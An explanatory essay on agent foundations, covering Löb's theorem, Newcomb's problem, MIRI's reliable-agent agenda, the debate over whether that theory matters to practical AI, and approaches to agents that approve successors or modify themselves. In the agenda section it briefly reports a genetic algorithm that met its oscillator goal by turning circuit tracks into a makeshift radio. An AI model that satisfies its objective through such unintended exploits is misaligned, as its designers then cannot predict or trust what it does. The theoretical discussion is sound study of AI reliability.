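# Whether the foundational theory of agents and self-reference matters for practical AI and its effects on society

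## Agents, self-reference and the theory in dispute

Agent foundations is the study of agents in general. It covers what it means for a system to pursue a goal, how it should choose, and how it can reason about itself. Researchers in the field work mostly with definitions and theorems, drawing on mathematical logic, probability theory and the philosophy of rational choice. Much of the work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers hoped it would help people build powerful AI that does what its designers intend. Whether it can help is disputed. Companies have built very capable AI with little use of this theory, and critics question whether its results matter to real systems or to the society affected by them.

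### Three terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it predicts they will cause. A commuter who sees the rain, guesses how late the bus will be and calls a taxi is an agent by this definition, but a thermostat is not, because it reacts to the temperature without predicting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that philosophers usually have people in mind when they use the word. But researchers in agent foundations want results that would hold for a person, a program or anything else that chooses.

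Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, and mostly of how that reasoning ought to go. The orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the results:

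EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose the commuter values arriving on time by bus at 10 and arriving late at 0. The taxi is always on time, but its fare lowers the value to 6. If the bus is on time 70% of the time, its expected utility is 7, so the commuter should take it. At 50%, its expected utility is 5, so the commuter should take the taxi. The word "if" in the formula seems unproblematic here, but much of agent foundations is about cases where it causes problems.

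Self-reference ordinarily means that something refers to itself. The standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is untrue if it is true and true if it is untrue. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, extends the term to thoughts, computer programs and models. In agent foundations it means a system's reasoning about itself, its copies, its successors, or others who reason about it. People do this all the time. For example, someone who puts the alarm clock across the bedroom has predicted that, half asleep, they would switch off any clock within reach. This prediction involves no paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) points out that self-reference alone doesn't produce one, since "This sentence contains four words" is simply false. In mathematical logic, though, self-reference leads to firm limits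 on what a system can prove about itself.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply and check. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In work published in 1931, Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. The relation "this is a proof of that" then becomes a relation between numbers, so a system strong enough for arithmetic can express, and sometimes prove, statements about its own proofs.

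Logicians write □P for "P is provable in T", where T is the system under discussion. The sign ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. So ¬□⊥ is the statement that T does not prove a contradiction, or in other words that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is then:

If T is consistent and can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic, T does not prove ¬□⊥.

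No such system can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also gives a formal version, which T itself can prove: ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. What about a sentence equivalent to its own provability? Martin Löb answered three years later with something much more general:

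If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

This too has a version that T can prove about itself: □(□P → P) → □P.

Everything that Peano Arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every P. But Löb showed that Peano Arithmetic proves this conditional only when it already proves P, which makes the conditional trivial. For example, Peano Arithmetic does not prove 2 + 2 = 5, so it cannot prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" either, even though that conditional is true.

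The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof through a joke. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its first half, so Santa Claus exists. That reasoning has just established that if S is true then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Logicians know this as Curry's paradox. Arithmetic cannot express "true" in the way the joke requires, but it can express "provable", and with that substitution the paradox turns into a valid proof:

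1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Gödel's methods supply a sentence S for which T proves that S is equivalent to □S → P.
3. T can prove that from any proof of S one could construct a proof of □S → P, and also a proof of □S. Joining the two gives a proof of P. So T proves □S → □P.
4. With the assumption in step 1, T proves □S → P.
5. That is what S is equivalent to, so T proves S.
6. Since T proves S, it also proves □S, because it can verify the proof.
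7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The statement ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proved either, Löb's theorem with ⊥ for P would give a proof of ⊥, and T would be inconsistent.

Apart from the construction of S, the argument uses only three facts about provability in T: if T proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable; T can prove that if an implication and its premise are provable, so is its conclusion; and T can prove the first of these facts about itself. The theorems therefore apply to any consistent system that reasons about its own proofs, provided its rules are checkable and it has enough arithmetic, regardless of its subject matter or who or what runs it. Adding axioms does not remove the limitation. If ¬□⊥ is added to T, the result is a stronger system with its own consistency statement, which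 it cannot prove.

The second incompleteness theorem is narrower than people often assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that it concerns derivation inside one particular system, and that mathematicians can often establish that system's consistency by other means. A system's proof of its own consistency would also be poor evidence, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent.

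### A choice that someone else has predicted

Self-reference also arises when someone else reasons about an agent, and the standard case is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it known. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in Scientific American, included Nozick's restatement for a wide readership. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the being has predicted that you will take only the second box, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both leaves you $1,000 better off whatever the second box contains. Yet people who take both almost always leave with $1,000, and people who take only the second almost always leave with $1 million. The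 usual expected-utility calculation favours taking only the second box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. One-boxers read the "if" in the expected-utility formula as "given the news that I take this action", while two-boxers read it as "as an effect of my taking it". Nozick, who defended taking both, objected to the first reading with the example of a man who gives up an academic career because a taste for scholarship is a sign of a fatal gene he may carry. The choice changes the evidence about his genes but not the genes themselves. One-boxers have to explain why a prediction based on the chooser's own reasoning is different.

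### The programme for highly reliable agents

MIRI's researchers thought that puzzles like these would matter for advanced AI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research agenda whose largest part they called "highly reliable agent designs", which later writers shortened to HRAD. They wanted to design an agent that would dependably pursue its goals, even in situations its programmers never imagined, and they did not think testing could give enough assurance of this. In one experiment they cited, a genetic algorithm set to produce an oscillator succeeded with a circuit that used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simplified model of the circuit would have left out the radio effect.

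Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon's work did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large to build, but it shows what a practical chess program approximates, and without it one could hardly say why a given shortcut deserved confidence.

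They accepted that people might build generally intelligent systems before developing this theory, and wrote that existing accounts of "what would happen if", though flawed, seemed strong enough to support smarter-than-human AI. But they worried that such systems could go wrong systematically. They chose their problems partly because they thought ordinary AI research might not solve them.

The clearest outside description of the programme comes from a sceptic, Daniel Dewey, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He wrote it as head of technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had made a grant to MIRI. He understood highly reliable agent design (HRAD) as an attempt to give a complete, principled and theoretically satisfying description of the basics of reasoning and decision-making, and he listed four topics within it.

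Epistemology, which Soares and Fallenstein call "realistic world-models", is the question of how an agent should learn about a world that physically contains it. They start from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, in which an ideal predictor considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and raises the weight of those that fit its observations. Solomonoff's predictor is outside the environment and observes it through a single channel, and nobody had an equally clear account of a predictor inside its environment.

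Within HRAD, decision theory concerns choices that have logical ties to other things in the world, such as the choices of copies or the forecasts of predictors. One example is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. But the two run the same program, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. A better theory would have to account for that link and specify how far it extends, for example to a copy in another programming language or to one that acts the same way 98% of the time. Dewey adds that an agent following the theory should have no weakness that others could profitably exploit through threats.

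Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a contraption of chutes and levers that drops a ball out of one of two exits. A reasoner may know every part of the contraption and still be unable to work out which exit the ball will take. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this doubt, because it assumes that the reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

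Vingean reflection is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. An agent building a more intelligent successor cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, since an agent that could do so would already be as smart. The agent has to judge the successor in general terms. Löb's theorem blocks one natural way of doing this in formal logic, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

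Dewey wrote that if all four efforts succeeded, their results should combine into a full description, leaving efficiency aside, of a system that pursues a goal in the world. Ideally they would also explain why no rival description is satisfactory. As he reconstructed the argument for seeking such a description, designers who lack one will probably make many mistakes, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic in a sufficiently powerful system.

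### Inside and outside the world

The connection between the four topics is easier to see in a later MIRI survey, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which introduces two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, as people and computers do.

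Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its history and weights each program for an environment by 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, and it can never be part of the computable environments it considers.

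Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as aspects of one problem. She has no clear boundary through which she receives inputs and sends outputs. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She can reason about herself and change herself, for better or worse. And she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and some of her parts may come to work against her goals.

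Suppose Emmy must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and she knows her own workings so well that she is certain she will take the $5. To find the expected utility of taking the $10, she computes the probability of each outcome given that she takes it. The probability that she takes it is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero, and she cannot use it to work out that taking the $10 is better. Alexei avoids this problem because his model of the game does not include his own choice. Real people can take the $10, but there was no theory of how an agent that is part of its world can reason soundly about actions it will not take.

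Companies in 2026 make AI in a very different way. Engineers start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or more of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm adjusts these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. Further training rewards answers that human or automated graders prefer, and solutions that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. Nobody has to write in a rule for weighing outcomes or a position on Newcomb's problem. Dewey had already observed that, in the machine learning of his day, decision-making methods emerge implicitly while a system learns to approximate some function, such as a policy that earns high reward. The resulting systems plan, write software and act for their users, and their makers did not first have to solve any of the four problems on Dewey's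 list.

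## The argument that the theory is either unavoidable or irrelevant

The success of AI companies without this theory seems to support its critics. Years earlier, critics had made a more general argument, which applies however AI developers end up working. They argued that nobody needs to look for the results of agent foundations in advance, because developers will find them for themselves if capable AI requires them, and the results don't matter if it doesn't.

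### The exchange of 2013

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI posted *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* on the web forum LessWrong, announcing a draft paper written with Marcello Herreshoff. A tiling agent approves successors that decide in much the same way and have much the same goals as it does, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obvious way to describe such an agent in formal logic runs into the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had technical ways round it for agents that decide by proof, but only a crude extension to agents that use probabilities. Yudkowsky did not expect a realistic AI to work like the agents in the paper, but wrote that anyone who couldn't solve even these simplified problems must be very far from building an AI that remains stable as it changes itself.

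In the comments a sceptic, apparently Nick Beckstead, asked for a realistic case in which an AI would have trouble with a Löbian problem. The sceptic also asked why the eventual builders of advanced AI should be expected to have trouble with it if MIRI left it alone, since humans evolved without such trouble.

Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the paper at a MIRI workshop, answered the first question with the example of an agent that can kill itself in exchange for $10. If the agent has no grounds for believing that its future decisions will turn out well, it has no clear reason to refuse. The sceptic thought that only an agent relying on proofs would have this problem. Christiano agreed that real agents probably wouldn't use logic so naively, but replied that using probabilities only weakens the impossibility results, and that nobody had yet shown how any agent could reason soundly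 about its own reasoning.

The second question led to the sceptic's dilemma, that overcoming Löbian obstacles would either never be necessary or happen in the ordinary development of AI. An example about early logicians showed that this claim was fairly modest. The sceptic might have objected to a logician who believed that, without their work, nobody would formalise logic properly and thinking machines would never work. But the sceptic would have had no objection to a logician who hoped only that one more person's work would make thinking machines come a bit sooner or go a bit better.

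Christiano replied that people might build powerful AI without good frameworks for understanding its behaviour. People who had never heard of proofs or probabilities might still manage to build deep belief nets, a kind of neural network, by trial and error. Someone who understood proof and probability would be better placed to work out what an extremely powerful network of this kind would do. People would then have more reasonable expectations of the system, which would help them prepare for it and make it safe. Research could also change how fast understanding grows relative to the ability to build AI.

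Christiano then conceded the other half of the argument. To the extent that nobody can build these systems without understanding them deeply, he wrote, "what we're doing won't matter", apart from the indirect benefit of having people who care about safety make modest technical contributions. His best single guess was that building powerful agents does require a good understanding of reasoning. He was therefore defending the research for the sake of a possibility he thought less likely than the alternative, which is as consistent as buying fire insurance without expecting a fire.

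Yudkowsky offered a different defence, that the Löbian problem was useful as a precise example of standard methods failing when a reasoner applies them to itself. Researchers who want to make progress on a vague difficulty, he argued, have to start from something precise. He did not think the Löbian problem was itself the thing to fear, and he thought people able to build a safe AI might well resolve it as a side effect of doing something else.

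Elsewhere in the thread, a machine-learning student called Jacob argued that the results were unavoidable, because most of the issues MIRI was working on were prerequisites for any sort of AI and researchers would solve them as a by-product of more fundamental work. The respondent, apparently Christiano again, thought this quite likely, and thought it very likely that the results were at least either "necessary for any AI or they are useless for any AI". Even so, the respondent thought the work could help people understand AI and cope with its effects. If researchers were lucky enough to find the important ideas well before anyone had practical tools that used them, there would be more time to explore the consequences. But the respondent expected that even a very successful programme would probably produce many interesting theoretical ideas and few clues about which of them would matter most.

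### A later restatement

The argument came up again a few years later, when Bensinger explained in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI's researchers weren't trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". They worked on decision theory because its puzzles seemed to reveal gaps in the best available account of what good reasoning is and how it works.

A machine learning researcher who replied agreed with much of this but was not going to switch to decision theory. The researcher wrote that if people can't build powerful AI without agent foundations, leaving the subject alone for now is no big loss. The researcher was worried that people might be able to build it without agent foundations and cause a catastrophe.

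The reasoning behind the first half is that if powerful AI can't be built without the theory, the theory must come first, however late either arrives. If it can be, people could build it before they have the theory, and early research might then make a difference.

The researcher still did not take up the theory, for reasons that had little to do with the dilemma. The first powerful AI systems might not look much like the good reasoners that MIRI studied, and the theory might be too hard to finish before those systems arrived. The researcher expected people to make the first systems safe with methods designed for machine learning, and then to use them to help solve agent foundations before building anything much more capable. In the same discussion, gsastry was less sure that advanced AI would have so little in common with an ideal reasoner, and brought up the Carnot engine, the ideal heat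 engine of physics, as a comparison. So someone can reject the dilemma entirely and still think the research is a poor use of the next few years. That conclusion depends on estimates of how hard the theory is and how soon powerful AI will arrive, which the dilemma was supposed to make unnecessary.

If developers do need a result from the theory, someone who finds and publishes it early may bring powerful AI closer. The early work would then make a difference, but not the one MIRI wanted. In 2013, a commenter pointed out that the tiling problem could equally well be described as a problem about planning and predicting oneself. Described that way, it looks like an obstacle to making AI capable at all, and the commenter wondered whether it was wise to invite more people to work on it in public.

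### The premises

Let R be any result of agent foundations, such as a way round the Löbian obstacle. The dilemma then runs:

1. Either AI developers need R to build capable AI, or they do not need it.
2. If they need R, they will find it whether or not anyone looks for it early.
3. If they will find R anyway, finding it early makes no difference to how AI affects society.
4. If they do not need R, then R is irrelevant, and finding it early makes no difference to how AI affects society.
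5. Therefore, finding R early makes no difference to how AI affects society.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one of its four premises. Write N for "developers need R", F for "developers will find R anyway" and D for "finding R early makes a difference". With ∨ for "or", the premises are N ∨ ¬N, N → F, F → ¬D and ¬N → ¬D, and the conclusion is ¬D. If N is true, then F follows, and ¬D follows from F. If N is false, ¬D follows from the fourth premise.

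The 2013 sceptic had asserted little of this argument. "Either it will never be necessary, or developers will solve it" is logically equivalent to "if it is necessary, developers will solve it", which is premise 2. It does not cover results that developers can do without. The statement that the results are "necessary for any AI or they are useless for any AI" amounts to "if they are not necessary, they are useless", which is close to the first half of premise 4. But that statement came from a defender of the research, who could accept it because results that are "useless for any AI" may still be useful to people trying to cope with AI.

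Another participant under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* objected to framing the question as an "either … or". Suppose two people are each 95% confident that R is either necessary or useless. Ann thinks it 90% likely to be useless and 5% likely to be necessary. Ben thinks it 30% likely to be useless and 65% likely to be necessary. They agree on the 95% but disagree about nearly everything that would help someone decide what to do. The participant suggested asking instead for the probability that R is useless, and the probability that it is necessary if it isn't useless. For Ann the second number is 5/10, or 50%. For Ben it is 65/70, or about 93%. So if R is useful at all, Ben thinks developers will almost certainly need it, while Ann thinks there's an even chance they could build capable AI without ever coming across it.

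### What "need" and "irrelevant" can mean

Premise 1, which has the form "N or not N", is safe only if "need" means the same thing there as in premises 2 and 4. The word has at least three meanings in this debate.

The claim that AI needs R can mean that the builders must know R, so nobody can build capable AI until somebody has worked R out. It can also mean that any capable system must embody R, whether or not anyone knows R. For example, a child who learns to ride a bicycle steers in a way that fits the mechanics of balance without being able to write those mechanics down. Or it can mean that safe or predictable operation depends on R. People could then build a capable system without R, but they couldn't rely on it or foresee what it would do.

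Premise 2 is most plausible when the builders must know R, because they then can't finish until someone has found it. The premise is much weaker if the system only has to embody R. Training may produce a network that behaves as the theory describes even though the people who trained it don't know the theory. And if only safety depends on R, developers can have a capable system, and strong commercial reasons to use it, before they notice that anything is missing.

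So a defender of the dilemma should take "need" to mean that builders must know the result. But premise 4 then implies that every result that builders don't have to know is irrelevant, including results that every capable system embodies and results that its safety depends on.

"Irrelevant" is ambiguous too. It may mean that developers don't need a result to build a system, that the result has no bearing on how the finished system behaves, or that it has no bearing on society. On the weakest reading, premise 4 begins with a truism, since it only repeats that developers don't need R for building, and nothing follows from this about society. On the strongest reading, the consequence for society does follow, but the dilemma gives no argument that a result developers can do without has no bearing on society. Readers can easily slide from one reading to the other without noticing.

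| Kind of result | Must builders know it? | Does it bear on behaviour? | Does it bear on society? | Does the dilemma cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build capable AI without knowing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if premises 2 and 3 are true |
| Every capable system embodies it, with effects on people | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe or predictable operation depends on it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
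| It describes no real system, but people act on it | No | No | Yes | No |
| It describes real systems, but in ways that affect nobody | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| It describes no real system, and nobody acts on it | No | No | No | Yes |

The fourth row covers results that can affect society through the people who believe them, even if the results apply to no real AI. For example, a theorem about ideal agents could lead a government to demand some guarantee, or to give up on demanding it, and the effect might well be bad.

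### Bridges before mechanics

People built bridges for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the mechanics that explains why they stand. The simplest kind is a wooden beam laid across a stream. Suppose the beam's own weight puts the wood under a fifth of the stress that would break it. A carpenter who has built many of these now wants to cross a river, and makes a beam of the same wood with every dimension doubled.

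The new beam has eight times the volume, so it weighs eight times as much. That weight acts over twice the span, which makes the bending effect sixteen times as great. The thicker beam resists bending eight times as well, so the stress in the wood doubles, from a fifth of the breaking stress to two fifths. The stress grows in proportion to the size, so at five times the original dimensions the beam breaks under its own weight. Galileo published reasoning of this kind in 1638.

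The carpenter clearly didn't need the result from mechanics to build the small bridge. Yet every beam that stays up embodies it, in the sense that the stress in the wood is below the breaking stress, and anyone who wants to know how large a beam can safely be depends on it. The result therefore belongs in the second and third rows of the table. When the dilemma is applied to the carpenter, it fails at premise 4, which becomes the claim that mechanics is irrelevant to bridges and the people who cross them because carpenters can build bridges without it. The carpenter's long record of success is good evidence about the next small bridge, but mechanics is needed to show at what size that record becomes a poor guide, as it is for the big bridge.

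A result that developers don't need for this year's systems may still become necessary for their successors. Designing a kilometre-long suspension bridge requires mechanics that a village carpenter can ignore, and something similar may be true of AI. The machine-learning researcher who restated the dilemma found it plausible that building safe systems much more powerful than humans would require the kind of understanding agent foundations aims at, and also plausible that it would not.

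Jonah Sinick, the most persistent critic in the 2013 thread, used early bridges to argue against the theory. Their builders faced trillions of possible combinations of design and material, and narrowed them down by experiment. One trial showing that a material is too weak for any bridge rules out every design that uses it. Sinick expected general AI to be developed the same way, and thought work on its safety would become much more feasible once people could see what the first such AI would look like. Before then, a researcher who chose one model of AI to study might be choosing from 10 billion equally likely candidates. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has to guess the exact design, because useful ideas in computer science carry over from one program to another.

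Galileo's reasoning does carry over in this way. It holds for oak and pine beams of any shape because every beam has a weight, a span and a breaking stress that anyone can measure. Agent foundations would need quantities or concepts that apply as widely to AI systems, and the bridge example gives no reason to think it has them. The example shows only that a theory may still tell us something about what people built without it. Sinick's method also works only if builders survive a failure and can learn from it, and the people who worry about catastrophic AI doubt that they would.

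### Where the argument stands for present systems

Christiano's possibility of powerful AI without good frameworks for understanding it was speculation in 2013. It is now a fair description of how companies work, so for present systems the answer to "must builders know the results?" is no. That takes them out of the first row of the table and leaves premises 2 and 3 with no work to do. The critic's case about them rests on premise 4. For later and more capable systems all four premises are still in play, and each depends on a question that logic alone can't answer:

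1. Which results, if any, do people need in order to build capable AI, and is it the builders who must know them or the systems that must embody them?
2. Where developers do need a result, will they find it in the ordinary course of their work, and will they do so before they deploy a system whose safety depends on it?
3. If developers would have found a result anyway, does society gain or lose anything when someone finds it years earlier?
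4. Can a theory that developers do not use still explain or predict what their systems do, well enough for people to act on it?

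## Does an AI that changes itself need a theory of self-trust?

Of all the results agent foundations aims at, a way around the Löbian obstacle looks like the one developers are most likely to need. An AI that rewrites its own code, or builds its own replacement, has to judge whether the new version will still pursue the old version's goal. Löb's theorem seems to prevent a logical agent from approving any version that reasons as well as the agent itself does. If real AI had this problem, developers would have to solve it before they could build an AI that kept improving itself.

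### How the obstacle arises

Imagine an agent that reasons in a formal system T, which contains arithmetic and some axioms describing the agent's surroundings. The agent has a goal G and acts by one rule. It performs an action b only after finding a proof in T of b → G, the statement that G comes about if b happens. It now has the chance to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. By its own rule, it must first prove that building the successor leads to G. The obvious argument goes:

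1. The successor performs b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor performs b, then □(b → G).
3. Anything provable in T is true, so b → G.
4. The successor performs b, so G comes about.

The argument fails at step 3. The agent can't predict what a smarter successor will do, so it needs the conditional □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b the successor might take. Proving this for all statements would mean proving that T is sound, i.e. that everything T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, T proves the conditional only where it already proves b → G. For example, if T proved "if T proves that smashing the agent's only computer achieves G, then smashing it achieves G", T would also prove that smashing the computer achieves G. So the agent must either prove for itself that each action the successor might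 take achieves G, which leaves it little need for the successor, or reject the successor.

This difficulty can arise even when nothing is wrong with the successor. A person who believes that T is sound can go through the four steps and correctly conclude that the successor is safe to build. But T does not prove that T is sound, and the agent acts only on T's theorems. An agent that never changes its code has the same difficulty, because its future self is in effect a successor that uses the same T.

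### Successors with a weaker logic

The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be a system like the one above. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ extends T₁ in the same way. None of these systems contains a statement of its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

Suppose there are three generations of agents, where A₂ reasons in T₂, A₁ in T₁ and A₀ in T₀. A₂ can approve A₁ because the soundness of T₁ is an axiom of T₂, and that axiom supplies the missing step 3. A₁ can approve A₀ in the same way. But A₀ has no axiom about the soundness of T₀ or any theory close to it, so it can't approve a successor like itself.

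A designer could start a billion levels up, which is not much harder to describe than starting at T₂, and many generations would then pass before the levels ran out. But every generation would still reason in a weaker system than its parent, even though it was meant to be an improvement. No agent could approve another at its own level, either. These agents don't tile, in the sense of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, because the pattern changes a little with each copy.

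Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets closer by changing what the agent has to prove. In Payor's example, a bot can be asked whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts some other program as its successor. Its designer wants every bot in the line of successors to take the chocolate. In the obvious design, a bot accepts a successor only after proving that the successor and all later bots will take the chocolate. For the reason above, a bot with this design can't accept a copy of itself.

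Under Payor's alternative, a bot is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. A bot using this standard accepts exactly the successors that are provably good, so it is trivial to prove that the bot itself is good, and it can accept its own copy.

People who trust T can conclude that every bot in the line will take the chocolate. The bot can't, since it would have to infer "this is good" from "there is a proof that this is good". The design is also brittle, as Payor acknowledges. The bot turns down a harmless program that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists, rather than for the safety proof itself.

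### Degrees of belief

Another way around the problem is to stop requiring proof. The proof of Löb's theorem combines many steps without losing certainty, but a reasoner that works with probabilities can lose confidence at each step. If it is 99% sure of A, and 99% sure that A implies B, it may be only 98% sure of B. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes. But probabilities create a different difficulty, because new evidence can lower them, whereas a proof remains valid whatever else one learns. Yudkowsky gave this as the reason one of the methods in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* would not work for agents that maximise expected utility.

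In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed how much a probabilistic reasoner can know about its own beliefs. Write P(φ) for the probability it gives to a sentence φ. They proved that there is a coherent way of assigning probabilities such that

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

So the reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any degree of precision short of exactness. A relative of the liar sentence shows why they can't be exact to the reasoner. Let L be the sentence "my probability for L is below 50%". If the reasoner's probability for L were below 50%, it would be certain of that, and therefore certain of L, which would make the probability 100%. If the probability were above 50%, the reasoner would be certain that L is false, which would make it 0%. The probability must therefore be exactly 50%. The reasoner can be certain that it is between 49.999%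 and 50.001%, but must remain unsure whether it is below 50%, and that small uncertainty is enough to avoid a contradiction.

This shows that near-complete self-knowledge is consistent. It doesn't provide a way to make decisions, and no computer could run it, because no program can give probability 1 to everything provable in arithmetic and 0 to everything refutable. Christiano thought the work was plausibly, but not obviously, a significant contribution.

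Reflective oracles, a later construction by Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, have a similar limitation. They let agents form hypotheses about themselves and similar agents. Demski points out in *seeking collaborators*, an overview of tiling research, that the oracles do this by letting a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. It's easy to trust a successor if you can foresee everything it will do, but the original problem was how to trust one whose actions you can't foresee.

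Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, runs on an ordinary computer, though far too slowly for practical use. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that will pay $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This yields a form of self-trust. If the inductor learns only that it will later give φ a probability of about 80%, it gives φ about 80% now:

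P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) ≈ 80%) ≈ 80%.

If it kept pricing such sentences at 70 cents, a trader could keep buying them at that price and selling them later at 80. So the inductor defers to its later, better-informed beliefs without having to predict the reasoning behind them or assume they will always be right.

However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. It rules out an endless series of mistakes but allows any finite number. That may be good enough for beliefs about arithmetic. But an agent about to overwrite its own goals needs to be right on that occasion, and a theorem about the limit doesn't establish whether it is. Demski mentions in an overview a limited tiling result for agents that decide by logical induction.

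### Changing the logic of belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, asked which assumptions about belief lead to Löb's theorem. Philosophers and game theorists commonly assume that an agent that believes *p* also believes that it believes *p*. This assumption, together with self-referential sentences and two standard rules of inference, gives Löb's theorem for belief. The usual logics also assume that an agent never believes a contradiction, and combining this with Löb's theorem produces an inconsistency. Ahrenbach therefore drops the first assumption. In the resulting logics, an agent can believe "if I believe *p*, then *p*" without already believing *p*.

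An agent that acts on proofs can't drop the same assumption, because it is a fact of arithmetic that if T proves a statement, T can also prove that it does so. Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge has another problem. It assumes that agents know only truths and that they know everything the logic proves. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that these two assumptions contradict each other when the language contains self-referential sentences. Let D be the sentence "I know that D is false". If D were true, the agent would know that D is false, and since it knows only truths, D would be false. This proves that D is false. The agent knows what it can prove, so it knows that D is false. But this is what D asserts, so D is also true. The proof doesn't use the assumption that Ahrenbach dropped, so dropping it isn't enough to avoid the contradiction for agents that can reason about their own knowledge.

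### Trust as not wanting to make changes

Demski and colleagues instead count one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They then ask when an agent that maximises expected utility trusts its own later decisions in this sense.

Many ways of deciding fail this test. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that takes the result as given will refuse. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. So an agent that expects to refuse has a reason, before the toss, to change itself into one that pays.

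Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes this reason. An updateless agent always does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in, so it pays the $10. In one version of the theory, the agent picks a single plan that covers everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues proved that this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. For any such plan, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, and it is just as good if the outcome depends only on outward behaviour.

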